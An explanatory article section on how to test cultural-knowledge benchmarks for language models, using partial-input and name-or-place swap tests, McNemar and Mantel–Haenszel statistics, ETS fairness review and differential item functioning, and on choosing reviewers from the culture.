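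Zeng and colleagues also studied the pattern of errors. They grouped 16 regional cuisines into five families, such as Sichuan with Hunan and Guizhou. A model with some knowledge should tend to confuse related cuisines, while one that guesses should spread its errors evenly. Across the 11 setups, between 9.8% and 22.4% of errors stayed within the right family. This share wasn't significantly different from the 18.1% they give for random guessing in nine setups, and it was lower in the other two. They conclude that the errors resemble guesses.

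The conclusion depends on the 18.1% baseline, which may be wrong. According to the paper's appendix, at least one of the three wrong options in each item came from the same family as the correct answer. Choosing at random among those three would then put about a third of the errors in that family. If the wrong options were instead drawn at random from all the other cuisines, the figure would be about 17.5%, much closer to the baseline. If the appendix is accurate, the models chose the related cuisine less often than chance, perhaps again because the unrelated ones were more famous. Counting how many wrong options in the published items share the correct answer's family would show which baseline is right.

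Even with the right baseline, this test can detect only fairly strong patterns, because each setup produced only about 160 to 230 errors. It also doesn't cover the correct answers. A model that scores 56% on four-option questions isn't guessing on every question, whatever pattern its errors show.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Another way to change the format is to remove the options and have the model write its own answer. CAB-Igbo, the benchmark in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asks 296 questions both ways, in English and Igbo. Each of its 888 distractors belongs to one of four kinds:

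| Kind of distractor | Mistake it represents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Western default | Reading Igbo customs through Western assumptions | 292 |
| Shallow description | Matching the surface of a custom but missing its meaning | 256 |
| Ethnolinguistic substitution | Giving a Yoruba or Hausa custom instead | 174 |
| Pan-African generalisation | Giving a broad stereotype about Africa | 166 |

For a proverb about sharing resources first through the extended family, for example, the Western default is that everyone should get an equal individual share. Labels like these could help identify which mistakes a model tends to make, but the published tables don't break down the models' wrong choices by type.

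For 59 of the questions, an Igbo linguist also graded the models' written explanations. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, scored 97.2% on choosing the right option and 26.0% on explanations. Both models are now old. Guessing explains little of the gap between the two scores, since GPT-4o mini's 87.0% is still 83% after correcting for chance.

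The multiple-choice format only required recognising the best of four options, while an explanation had to be completely accurate and specific to Igbo culture to earn full marks. The marking instructions also required the lower score when in doubt. The linguist could give partial credit but almost never did. GPT-4o mini's average score implies about four full marks, three half marks and 170 zeros. A more generous marker might have given some credit to many of the answers that scored zero.

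Nobody can check this with a single marker. When Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the other seven models' answers, it gave an average of 0.57 out of 2 for accuracy, compared with the linguist's 0.05. The paper reasonably treats the linguist as the more reliable judge, but a second Igbo expert's marks would be better evidence than a model's. It would also help if native speakers wrote explanations to be marked blind among the models' answers. If their short answers also got low marks, the standard would be too strict to measure the models' knowledge fairly.

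Using only 59 questions also limits precision. Each model answered them in three combinations of English and Igbo, so its 177 answers are not independent tests of its knowledge. At least one question in the benchmark also works badly without options because it refers to "the following criteria" for a good death. Even so, the small sample can't explain a gap of 85 points.

It is still unclear why the multiple-choice scores are so high. In English, seven of the eight models scored above 96%, including LLaMA 3 8B Lite, one of the smallest. Either these models can recognise a great deal about Igbo culture, or the options give away the answers. A distractor containing the phrase "absolute egalitarianism" may sound wrong to someone who has never heard the proverb. Shuffling the options significantly lowered four models' scores, so the order of the options affected some answers, but shuffling doesn't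 test the effect of their wording.

An options-only run would help explain the gap between choosing and explaining. If LLaMA 3 8B Lite still scored 80% without the questions, much of the gap would probably come from poorly written distractors. If its score fell to about 25%, that would suggest the models need the questions to find the answers. The gap would then more likely reflect the strict marking and the difference between recognising a fact and explaining it.

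Written answers are easier to mark when they are short and the question has one clear answer. Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model answer without options and using another model to check whether its answer matches the key. On mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with an exact check. It would work for a question about what a particular Igbo ritual is called, but less well for one about what people usually eat, because a good answer may not be in the key.

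### Judging one country at a time

A test can also keep the options but present them separately, as the true-or-false version of CulturalBench does. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *SCOPEBENCH* that this can change which mistake a model appears to make. They collected 975 norms that they consider universal, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 that are each specific to one of 49 countries, such as not standing chopsticks upright in rice. A model can err by treating a universal norm as local, or by applying a local norm too widely.

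When models simply labelled each norm universal or specific, GPT-4.1 called 70.0% of the universal norms specific, but only 3.4% of the specific ones universal. In a second format, the model chose from four countries, "this is a universal norm", and "none of the above". In a third, it saw one country at a time and said whether the norm was specifically tied to that country. These are the error rates of five of the 21 models in the last two formats:

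| Model | All options together: universal norm missed | All options together: local norm called universal | One country at a time: universal norm tied to a country | One country at a time: local norm tied to a wrong country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 5.4% | 0.2% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
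| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

When asked about one country at a time, all 21 models made more errors on local norms than on universal ones. For 11 of them, including the first three in the table, this was the reverse of the result when all the options appeared together. Someone who used only one format could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether Llama 4 Maverick makes more errors on local or universal norms.

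But the formats also define the errors differently. A model applies a local norm too widely if it chooses "universal" when it sees all the options together, or if it answers yes to any of three wrong countries when it is asked about one at a time. For example, people in both China and Japan avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice. If the norm is labeled as Chinese, answering yes for Japan counts as an error, even though the answer may be right and the model hasn't called the norm universal.

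The separate questions also favour models that tend to say no, because a model that always said no would make neither of the errors in the last two columns. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of tying local norms to wrong countries, at 3.0%, but it also rejected the right country 77.6% of the time. This rejection rate ranged from 34% to 78% across the 21 models, so it needs to appear beside the other two error rates.

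Liang and colleagues argue that offering the answer "this is a universal norm" makes models less likely to apply local norms too widely, while listing countries makes them more likely to choose a country when a norm is universal. This is plausible, but their experiment changes too much at once to establish it. A cleaner test would keep the list of countries and remove only the universal option.

Adding an "in most countries" option can prevent a question from creating a stereotype. Suppose an item asks where hosts offer guests something to drink, and the options are Iran, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. The model has to attribute a habit found almost everywhere to one nation. The added option lets it give the sensible answer. As with famous options, the writer has to balance how often this one is correct. In Liang and colleagues' six-option format, it is correct for 29% of the norms, so a model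 that always chose it would beat random guessing, which scores 17%.

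## Testing for cues by swapping names, foods and places

A swap test changes only the cultural detail in an item, such as a name, a food or a city. The item stays complete, whereas removing part of it can leave a question that nobody would ask. The test works only if the tester decides beforehand whether the answer should change.

Suppose Min-jun is going to a friend's housewarming in Seoul, and the model has to say whether the customary present there is toilet paper, bread and salt, kimchi, or an umbrella. Moving the party to Berlin is a relevant swap, because the answer should change from toilet paper to bread and salt, a traditional German housewarming present. Changing the guest's name to Lukas while keeping the party in Seoul is an irrelevant swap. The answer should still be toilet paper, because the question is about the custom in Seoul.

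A tester who confuses the two may think the city shouldn't matter and wrongly accuse the model of bias when its answer changes for Berlin. They may also think the guest's name should matter, and so praise the model for adapting when its answer changes to bread and salt for Lukas, missing that the model has used the name as a cue.

A good test needs both kinds of swap, because a model that ignores culture would pass every irrelevant swap, and a model that only matches presents to countries would pass the Berlin swap.

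### Maths and medicine in a new setting

Arithmetic word problems suit this test because changing a name, food or place doesn't change the answer. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) replaced these and other cultural details in 1,198 problems from GSM8K. They made versions for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. Fourteen models, all now old, attempted each problem three times and got credit only if all three answers were right. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell the most, by 5.9 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by as little as 0.3.

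Karim and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning in these models is not culturally neutral. But they also think the models have probably seen GSM8K during training, so any rewording might make it harder for a model to use what it had memorised. Replacing Lisa and her chocolate bars with Emma and her biscuits would show the effect of rewording alone, but the study didn't test this. Only 8.5% of the errors they classified were about currency or family relationships, and most of the rest were ordinary mistakes in reasoning or calculation.

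Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) did include a control in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*. They took 150 medical exam questions and added a patient's identity (a Muslim man from a Middle Eastern city), a cultural situation (symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque), or both. They did the same for Indigenous Canadian and Southeast Asian patients. A clinician confirmed that the correct answer stayed the same, which matters because a patient's background can affect a diagnosis. The control was a neutral sentence about the patient arriving with a relative and showing ID.

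GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% on the original questions and 90.7% with the neutral sentence. Adding only the identity or only the situation left its score at 90–91%, but adding both lowered it to 86.4%. The cultural details therefore account for about four points of the six-point drop from the original questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 94% with the neutral sentence to 87% with both details.

### The McNemar test

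Karim and colleagues checked whether such a drop could be due to chance by using a test for paired results that the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Suppose a model answers 200 items before and after an irrelevant swap. After the swap, 36 right answers become wrong, 12 wrong answers become right, and the other 152 stay right or stay wrong. The score falls by 24 items, or 12 percentage points.

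The 152 unchanged results carry no information about whether the swap helps or hurts. If it did neither, the 48 changed results should split roughly evenly, with about 24 in each direction. The test measures how far the split is from even. With *b* for the number that become wrong and *c* for the number that become right, a common version of the formula, used for example in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), is:

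χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|36 − 12| − 1)² / 48 = 529 / 48 ≈ 11.0

Subtracting 1 makes the test slightly more cautious. If the swap had no effect, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, and one as high as 11.0 less than once in 1,000 times, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Calculating the probability exactly, as for a series of coin tosses, is better when *b* + *c* is below about 25.

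A significant drop could still be caused by the new text being longer, clumsier or less familiar, rather than by the culture it mentions. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, which they aren't if the 200 items are 20 questions with ten names each.

A result near zero can occur even when the swap changes many results. If 36 items went from right to wrong and another 36 from wrong to right, 72 results would have changed, but the score would stay the same and the formula would give about 0.01. It is therefore important to report *b* and *c* as well. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri also define a flip rate, the share of items on which the model picks a different option after the change. This includes moves from one wrong option to another, which the McNemar test doesn't count.

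*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) points out that chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt, so some answers would flip even without a swap. Running the original items twice shows how many do. The tester should also keep the items that the model first got wrong. Without them, no answer can change from wrong to right, so *c* is zero and random variation looks like harm from the swap.

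For a relevant swap, the tester marks each version against its own answer key. The McNemar test can then show whether the model does better on the Seoul version than on the Berlin one. To find out whether the model adapts, the tester should count the pairs in which it gets both versions right.

### A different face beside the same food

*When Tom Eats Kimchi* (Kim, Thu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the appearance of a person in a photo affects how models identify the origin of food, festivals and clothing, even though it is irrelevant to the answer. The study used photos of food, festivals and clothing from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. An image generator replaced the person in each photo with someone of African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian appearance, which gave about 2,500 images including the originals. Three models then had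 to identify the country each item or festival came from. In one example, a model recognised a Cornish pasty from the United Kingdom when a white boy was in the picture, but called it a large dumpling from China when the person was an East Asian girl.

Accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average for the altered images, but only 2.0 points lower when the new person resembled the country's majority population. Both kinds of image went through the generator, so the two drops should be similar if editing damage explained everything. However, the generator changed less of the picture when the new person looked like the original one, so editing damage may still explain part of the difference.

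The effect was much larger for countries less familiar to the models. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, lost up to 58 points on images from the less familiar cultures, while drops for the United Kingdom and the United States were nearly all below 15 points. One explanation is that when a model can't identify the dish, it relies on the person's face, even though a face is weak evidence of where the food comes from. Azerbaijani plov, for example, can be hard to identify because it looks like rice dishes from neighbouring countries.

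InternVL, another of the models, changed least overall, partly because it often got the originals wrong too. In some categories its accuracy was below 20% whoever was in the picture, and a small drop is a good sign only if the original score was high.

### The same question in Ghana and the United States

In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) built a set of relevant swaps from American commonsense tests. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, chose 200 questions that she expected Ghanaians to answer differently. Volunteers from Ghana and the United States wrote right and wrong answers, rated them, and then answered the finished questions. This left 175 questions in three versions, one with no cultural markers, one set in Ghana and one set in the United States. For example, a question about saving coins mentions pesewas in the Ghanaian version and pennies in the American one.

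All three versions have the same four options, a right and a wrong answer from each country. For the coins, the right answers are a susu box (a Ghanaian money box) and a piggy bank. Because the options don't change, a different choice must come from the question or from random variation.

Llama 3 70B, now an old model but the best of those tested, chose the American answer 77% of the time in the American version and the Ghanaian answer 60% of the time in the Ghanaian version. It chose the Ghanaian answer 18% of the time in the American version, so it did adapt, but less reliably for Ghana. When Acquaye and colleagues removed the American options, it chose the right Ghanaian answer over the wrong one 88% of the time. Like the models that did better when told to assume a Portuguese context, it seems to have had more knowledge than it used.

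In the version without markers, Llama 3 defaulted to the American answer, choosing it 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23%. When given only the options, it chose each about 42% of the time. Acquaye and colleagues take this as evidence that the wording of the options didn't cause the preference. But even without names or places, the questions may still contain traces of their American origin.

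A model can move from 18% to 60% without understanding much about Ghana. It can get the coin question right just by associating pesewas with susu boxes. A better question is how Kojo can make Bronya, the Ghanaian Christmas, feel more magical for his family. The Ghanaian answer is plenty of food, drinks and fun games, but five of seven models chose a decorated tree and lights. Recognising that Kojo is a Ghanaian name isn't enough, because none of the options is famously Ghanaian.

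Acquaye and colleagues warn that their markers could reinforce stereotypes, for instance if a question identifies an ethnic group by its best-known food. Their swaps also change several things at once, including names, objects and pronouns, so the totals can't show which marker the model used.

### Hints and plain statements in conversation

Cues often build up over a conversation. For *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) wrote conversations for users from ten countries, varying only the cultural details. In one version, a French user might mention buying something from the retailer Fnac and give a French phone number. A second version replaces these implicit cues with neutral phrases, and a third adds the explicit cue "I am from France" to the neutral version. The user then asks a question about a picture, such as what temperature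 a thermometer shows.

The right temperature unit depends on the user, since an American expects Fahrenheit and a French person expects Celsius. When asked, the best model of each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. But the models used the right unit much less often, a problem that a test of cultural recognition alone would have missed. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering largely closed the gap for the strongest models.

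Other questions have no single right answer, such as whether 6 p.m. is afternoon or evening. For these, Miao and colleagues calculated a divergence score, the share of answers that differ from those in the neutral version:

*D*(culture) = P(answer with the cue ≠ answer in the neutral conversation)

| Model | Two hints | "I am from ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 7.3% |
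| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7.9% | 8.6% |

Each average has a margin of about 1.5 points, so only Qwen shows a clear difference between hints and plain statements. In every case, more than 90% of answers stayed the same. The score counts changes rather than improvements, so it is unclear whether those answers should have changed.

Miao and colleagues suggest that a low score for a country may mean the model's default answers already fit that country, but a model that ignored culture completely would also score zero for every country. When the user stated a country, Qwen, a Chinese model, changed its answer least often for China and Israel and most often for the United States. But each country has only 132 conversations, and Qwen changed just two answers for China and five for the United States. Miao and colleagues treat such differences as trends rather than rankings.

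A second score, the inter-culture score, compares a model's answers for different countries with each other instead of with its answer to the neutral version. If a model answers "evening" for six of the ten countries and "afternoon" for four, the answers differ in 24 of the 45 possible pairs, or 53%. This score generally rose with more hints.

### What a name does outside a test

Models also rely on such associations when nobody is testing them on culture. Pawar and colleagues measured this by adding names to requests for suggestions. Another model judged whether each response favoured a particular culture. The researchers then subtracted how often responses to the same requests without a name favoured that culture, because the models often suggested Japanese and Indian things even without a name.

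With Llama 3.1 8B, a Korean or Russian name raised the share of responses tailored to that culture by roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. The models tended to treat a name shared by several countries as belonging to one of them. When a request included the name James, 12% of responses across the models favoured the United States, 6% the United Kingdom and 0.6% Canada.

A user called Min-jun who grew up in Toronto could therefore get Korean recipes just because of his name. He might be happy with them, but the study didn't survey users. It shows that the association affects ordinary advice, but not that any benchmark caused it. It used single requests to models that are now old, so it doesn't show how often this happens in longer conversations or with newer models.

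### When the question states a false custom

Another kind of swap replaces a true statement about a country with a false one. CultureLens, the benchmark in *The Culture Within*, does this in 9,261 scenarios covering 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a wrapped present. The true statement is that people there don't open presents immediately, and the false one is that they do. The model has to decide what the host should do.

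| Model | Country only | Country and true norm | Country and false norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.2% | 92.6% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.2% | 93.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74.5% | 95.5% | 42.9% |

The table shows how often the models' written advice matched the documented norm. Stating a false norm lowered this rate by 32 to 47 percentage points compared with naming only the country. The models hadn't lost their knowledge of the documented norm. When the researchers stopped Llama from using the false statement internally, its score returned to 58.0%, almost exactly its score without the statement.

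If the background information in an item contains a stereotype, a model may answer according to the stereotype even if it would otherwise answer correctly, and the score will mostly measure whether the model follows the text. The 93–96% scores with a true norm are no better evidence of cultural knowledge, because the question supplies most of the answer.

Following the false norm is sometimes reasonable. The sentence "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving" could describe this particular household, in which case the host should open the present. A clearer item would attribute the claim to a source, such as a guidebook, and ask whether it is true of Indonesia in general. Further training on examples with false norms raised the models' scores to 85–93% when the norm was false and lowered them only slightly when it was true.

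### How swaps go wrong

Many older tests of stereotyping compare pairs of sentences that differ in a group or in what they say about it. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, compiled an early inventory of faults in four of these datasets. They labelled samples from each and estimated how many pairs had none of the faults:

| Dataset | Pairs without an identified fault |
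|---|---|
| StereoSet, words within a sentence | 6% |
| StereoSet, following sentences | 0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% |
| WinoBias, needing world knowledge | 22% |
| WinoBias, needing only grammar | 38% |
| Winogender | 58% |

Some of these faults are small, such as typing errors, but others make the result meaningless. In one StereoSet pair, a friend from Vietnam always brings rice for lunch in one sentence and pizza in the other. Blodgett and colleagues object that this reflects a broad stereotype about Asians, not one about Vietnamese people. The pair also confuses the two kinds of swap. StereoSet's scoring is based on the assumption that an ideal model would pick the stereotyped sentence half the time. But rice may simply be the more likely lunch, so picking it could be wrongly counted as bias.

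*BanStereoSet* (2024) adapts StereoSet for Bangla and reports corrections for five of the faults, including 58 sentences with unrelated groups or attributes and 35 that sounded unnatural. The team kept only sentences on which at least three annotators agreed. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes another clean-up of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and *StereoDetect* (2025) presents a reworked version of part of StereoSet. These repairs help people who use the old datasets, but anyone who makes new swaps can repeat the same mistakes.

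Automatic replacement can easily produce **unnatural combinations**. In the Pakistani version of one GSM8K problem, Lisa and Peter's chocolate bars become *sai bhaji*, a stew of spinach and lentils, and the question asks how many sai bhaji are in a box. A model may get this question wrong because it is nonsensical, not because of its Pakistani content. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) notes that a name and a food can each seem suitable alone but make an incoherent story together. Someone from the culture should therefore read the whole item after a swap.

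Changing several features at once makes a result hard to interpret. A CrowS-Pairs example compares "He is Asian and nerdy" with "She is white and outgoing", which changes gender, race and personality. Karim and colleagues report that models miscalculated when family terms such as *jija* replaced "wife". In Urdu, a jija is a sister's husband, so that swap changes the relationship as well as the language. The medical study avoided this problem by testing identity and situation separately before combining them. TaarofBench also avoids it, since its pairs differ only in a person's gender.

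Names cause a less visible version of the problem, because a name can signal class, age and gender as well as ethnicity. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between American first names to fill gaps in sentences. Across 300,000 responses, gender had the largest effect, followed by age, the name's popularity and then race. Replacing an old-fashioned English name with a fashionable Korean one could therefore change an answer for reasons unrelated to Korea.

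It helps to swap names that are otherwise similar. *It's All in the Name* (2019) pairs male and female names by how common they are and how strongly they indicate gender. A test that matched names only on how strongly they indicate gender might replace James with Sybil, which is much rarer. The same approach works across cultures if local people also judge the age and social class each name suggests. Using several names per group is better, because Pawar and colleagues found that some names produced many more tailored responses than others.

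A tester can also make changes that have nothing to do with the person's identity. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes replacing "Emily" with invented words such as "Zephyrox" as well as with "Lakisha", and changing "dedicated" to "committed" while keeping the name. For the housewarming item, the tester could replace Min-jun with another Korean name of similar age and popularity, and separately change "friend" to "colleague". If these edits change the answer as often as switching to "Lukas" does, the model is sensitive to rewording in general, and the switch to "Lukas" doesn't show that it relies on the name's nationality.

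## Reviewing items with people from the culture

Partial-input tests and swap tests compare a model's answers with a key that the tester trusts, so they can't reveal that the key is insulting, out of date, or true of only some people in the country. A reviewer who knows the culture can often spot these problems quickly.

A Korean reviewer would probably object to an item that asks which meat goes into *bosintang*, a traditional Korean summer stew, even though the keyed answer, dog, is accurate and a model may well get it right. People have long taunted Koreans for eating dogs, which most Koreans don't do, and a South Korean law passed in 2024 bans the dog meat trade from 2027.

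In another item, the question is what Min-jun's family in Seoul will do in late November, and the keyed answer is that they will make enough kimchi for the winter. Many city households now buy their kimchi, so this answer may fit his grandparents' generation better than his own. Customs can also belong to one region or class. An item in which a family's cook serves dinner in Delhi is realistic, but most people there don't employ a cook.

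Some faults only appear when someone reads the whole set. Forty items about Korea could each be fair and still cover only dishes, holidays and traditional dress, leaving out everyday matters such as paying rent or sitting exams.

### Fairness review in educational testing

Exam writers have dealt with these problems for decades. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the GRE and TOEFL, began voluntary fairness reviews in the 1960s and made them compulsory in 1980. Its *Guidelines for Developing Fair Tests and Communications* (ETS, 2022) require a review of anything that will go to 50 or more people outside the organisation. ETS wants item writers and reviewers to reflect the diversity of the population and to have the same training, because avoiding a fault takes fewer resources than removing it later.

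ETS calls a test fair if its scores are equally valid for different groups. A gap between two groups' average scores doesn't prove that a test is unfair, just as a tape measure isn't biased for showing that adults are taller than children. This view matches AERA's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional bodies publish jointly. Standard 3.2 makes test developers responsible for limiting the effect of irrelevant characteristics, including cultural ones, on scores. Smarter Balanced's *Bias and Sensitivity Guidelines* (2021), written for American school tests, cites this standard.

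Reviewers look for knowledge that an item requires but isn't meant to test. For example, someone who can multiply but has never used the metric system may get a multiplication item wrong if it requires converting 1.8 kilometres to metres. The same item would be fine in a test of metric conversion. ETS says a test shouldn't require knowledge of American topics such as food, customs and holidays unless the test is about those topics.

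ETS tells writers to avoid stereotypes, including flattering ones, unless valid measurement depends on them. It warns against using them as answer options, because people who choose a stereotype presumably believe it, and seeing it on a test may strengthen that belief. It also distinguishes "stereotypical" from "traditional". A picture of a woman cooking isn't necessarily a stereotype, but a collection of items in which women only cook is. ETS says traditional activities should not greatly predominate, though it doesn't ask for an equal balance, and the forty Korean items would break that rule.

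The guidelines need some adjustment for AI benchmarks. ETS mainly protects test takers, whereas most of the people a cultural benchmark describes will never see it. Any harm is more likely to reach them through a model that someone chose or trained using the items. Despite the warning about answer options, the exception for valid measurement covers control items, which offer kimchi as a tempting wrong answer, because they test whether a model relies on the stereotype. An insulting wrong answer is harder to defend, since one that is merely famous would usually work as well.

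### Comparing people with the same overall score

Reviewers miss things, so ETS also checks items for differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), written for readers without statistical training, explains that DIF occurs when people from two groups do about equally well overall but differ substantially on one item. The usual way to match people is by their score on the test or on a section of it.

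Here is an invented example. A reasoning test includes the item about what to take to a housewarming in Seoul, where the key is toilet paper. Of the 300 people who take the test, 150 are familiar with South Korea and 150 aren't. The table sorts them by their overall score:

| Overall score | Familiar, right | Familiar, wrong | Unfamiliar, right | Unfamiliar, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 16 | 18 | 42 |
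| Middle | 35 | 15 | 22 | 28 |
| High | 54 | 6 | 30 | 10 |

The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the rows into one odds ratio, α. Call the four counts in a row *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, from left to right, and their total *N*. Then, adding up over the rows:

α = Σ(*A* × *D* / *N*) / Σ(*B* × *C* / *N*)

Each row here has 100 people, so the top is (1,008 + 980 + 540) / 100 = 25.28, the bottom is (288 + 330 + 180) / 100 = 7.98, and α is about 3.17. Among people with similar overall scores, the odds of a right answer are about three times as high for those familiar with the country. If familiarity made no difference, α would be close to 1.

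ETS converts α to its own scale of item difficulty:

−2.35 ln(α) = −2.35 × 1.15 ≈ −2.7

A negative value means that the item is harder for the group that the tester suspects is at a disadvantage, in this case the people unfamiliar with South Korea. Zieky gives the rules for sorting items into three categories:

| Category | Value, ignoring the sign | How ETS uses the item |
|---|---|---|
| A | Below 1, or not significantly different from 0 | Preferred |
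| B | Everything between A and C | If there are too few suitable A items |
| C | At least 1.5, and significantly above 1 | Only if essential and judged not to be biased |

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) illustrates the cut-offs with an item that half of the advantaged group gets right. At a value of 1, just under 40% of equally able people in the other group would get it right, and at 1.5, about 35% would. The housewarming item is well into category C, and the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

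ETS requires a written reason and a second reviewer's agreement to use a category C item. If an item is identified as category C only after people have taken the test, reviewers who didn't work on that test, including some from outside ETS, examine it. They remove it from the scoring if they think it may be unfair.

### When a difference is a good sign

DIF doesn't prove bias. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than men with the same overall score do. The question is fair in a licensing test for nurses, who all ought to know the answer, but might not be in a test of general knowledge.

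The housewarming item works the same way. In a reasoning test, a value of −2.7 is suspicious, because the item seems to require knowledge of South Korea that the test isn't meant to measure. If the item is meant to test that knowledge, people who have it should do better, and a value near zero would be worrying. The first Min-jun item, where the key is kimchi, might well have a value near zero, because nearly everybody would get it right.

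The result also depends on how the tester matches people. Zieky describes a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions. People with equal totals are well matched on algebra but perhaps not on geometry, so a fair geometry question can show DIF. Similarly, if every item in a test is about South Korea, matching people on the total mostly matches them on knowledge of the country, so the expected advantage on a typical item largely disappears.

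That version of the test could help find cues. An outsider and a Korean with the same total score probably earned their points on different items, the outsider more often on items about famous details. Items that are unusually easy for outsiders, given their total scores, are therefore worth checking. To see whether an item requires cultural knowledge at all, a tester would match people on something else, such as a reading and reasoning test.

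Either analysis takes far more people than most benchmark projects recruit. BLEnD used five respondents per question in each country, and TaarofBench had 11 people in each of its three groups. With so few people, a team can collect reviewers' reasons but can't reliably estimate DIF for single items.

### DIF with models as the test-takers

Researchers have recently begun to use DIF on language models, which are easier to obtain than human test-takers. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran about 100 small models on translated versions of two benchmarks, MGSM (school mathematics) and Global MMLU (exam questions), treating the languages as the groups. They used the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages to adjust for some languages being harder overall. Then they tested whether each remaining item was harder or easier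 than expected compared with its English version.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that the differences come from particular items, not from whole languages. In MGSM, some problems kept nearly the same difficulty ranking in all 11 languages, while others moved across almost the whole range. Translation errors are an obvious possible cause, and someone who reads both languages could check the items whose rankings moved most. For a translated cultural benchmark, comparing difficulty rankings across languages would be an easy way to decide which items a bilingual reviewer should read first.

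In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used the Mantel–Haenszel method to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Thirteen of the 398 items showed DIF when they matched the models on a single overall score, but only one did when they matched them separately on direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. This resembles Zieky's algebra and geometry problem, although Stewart and colleagues caution that the narrower matching could also hide real differences between developers.

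Models from one developer share much of their training, so 21 of them provide less evidence than 21 unrelated test-takers. Neither study compares models with good knowledge of a culture to models without it. A future study could compare general models with versions trained further on local text, but most countries may not have enough independent pairs.

### Who counts as a reviewer

"A person from the culture" could be a retired farmer, a student in the capital or someone whose parents emigrated before she was born, and each will notice different faults. The three Indonesian graduates who answered ID-MoCQA did much worse on questions about provinces far from the country's centre, so Indonesian nationality is weak evidence that someone can review an item about Papua.

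Residents of the place an item describes are the best judges of whether a custom is current. People in the diaspora may remember the custom as it was when their family left. In TaarofBench, heritage speakers did much worse than native speakers where taarof was appropriate, so relying on them to approve answer keys would be risky. But people in the diaspora may be better than residents at recognising what foreigners already know about the culture, or which details people have used to mock them. A team could ask them whether a detail is well known abroad or offensive, and ask residents whether the key is accurate.

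*Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud et al., 2026), a benchmark of 11,862 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about 20 countries, includes unusually detailed information about the people who wrote its items. Two freelancers per country filled in templates in English and then translated them. All but one had lived in the country for at least 20 years or their whole life. However, 37 of the 40 had a university degree, only two were over 45, and both Indonesian writers were men with doctorates.

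Graduates can write excellent items about their own lives, but they are less likely to notice that a custom is specific to graduates, or that their parents' generation would answer differently. If a team can afford only a few reviewers, it makes sense to choose people who differ from the writers. For Macaron's Indonesian items, an older woman without a degree would be more useful than a third man with a doctorate.

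### Why a vote can favour the famous answer

Suppose 60% of people in a country follow a custom that foreigners have heard of, and the other 40% follow a different one. If each reviewer votes for their own custom, the famous one wins 68% of the time with five reviewers and 85% of the time with 25. Recruiting more reviewers at random therefore makes the other custom less likely to become the keyed answer. Reviewers may also vote for a custom they don't follow because they assume everyone else does, so a custom can win without being the most common.

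Strict agreement rules have a similar effect on which items are kept. CulturalBench kept a question only if at least four of five people agreed on an answer. An answer that 95% of local people would choose passes that rule 98% of the time, while one that 70% would choose passes only 53% of the time. The answers that everyone in a culture knows are probably also the most likely to be known abroad. If so, the rule will fill a benchmark with famous details even if no writer intends it. The link with fame is a guess, but a team could test it by comparing how famous the correct answers are in the items it kept and those it dropped.

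Recording the reasons as well as the votes makes it easier to see what a disagreement is about. These are invented responses to the item about Min-jun's family making kimchi for the winter:

| Reviewer | Accepts the key? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 67, village in South Jeolla | Yes | We still do it every year |
| Aged 45, Seoul | Yes | My mother-in-law organises it |
| Aged 34, grew up in Los Angeles | Yes | Korean families are known for it |
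| Aged 29, Seoul | No | My parents buy theirs now |

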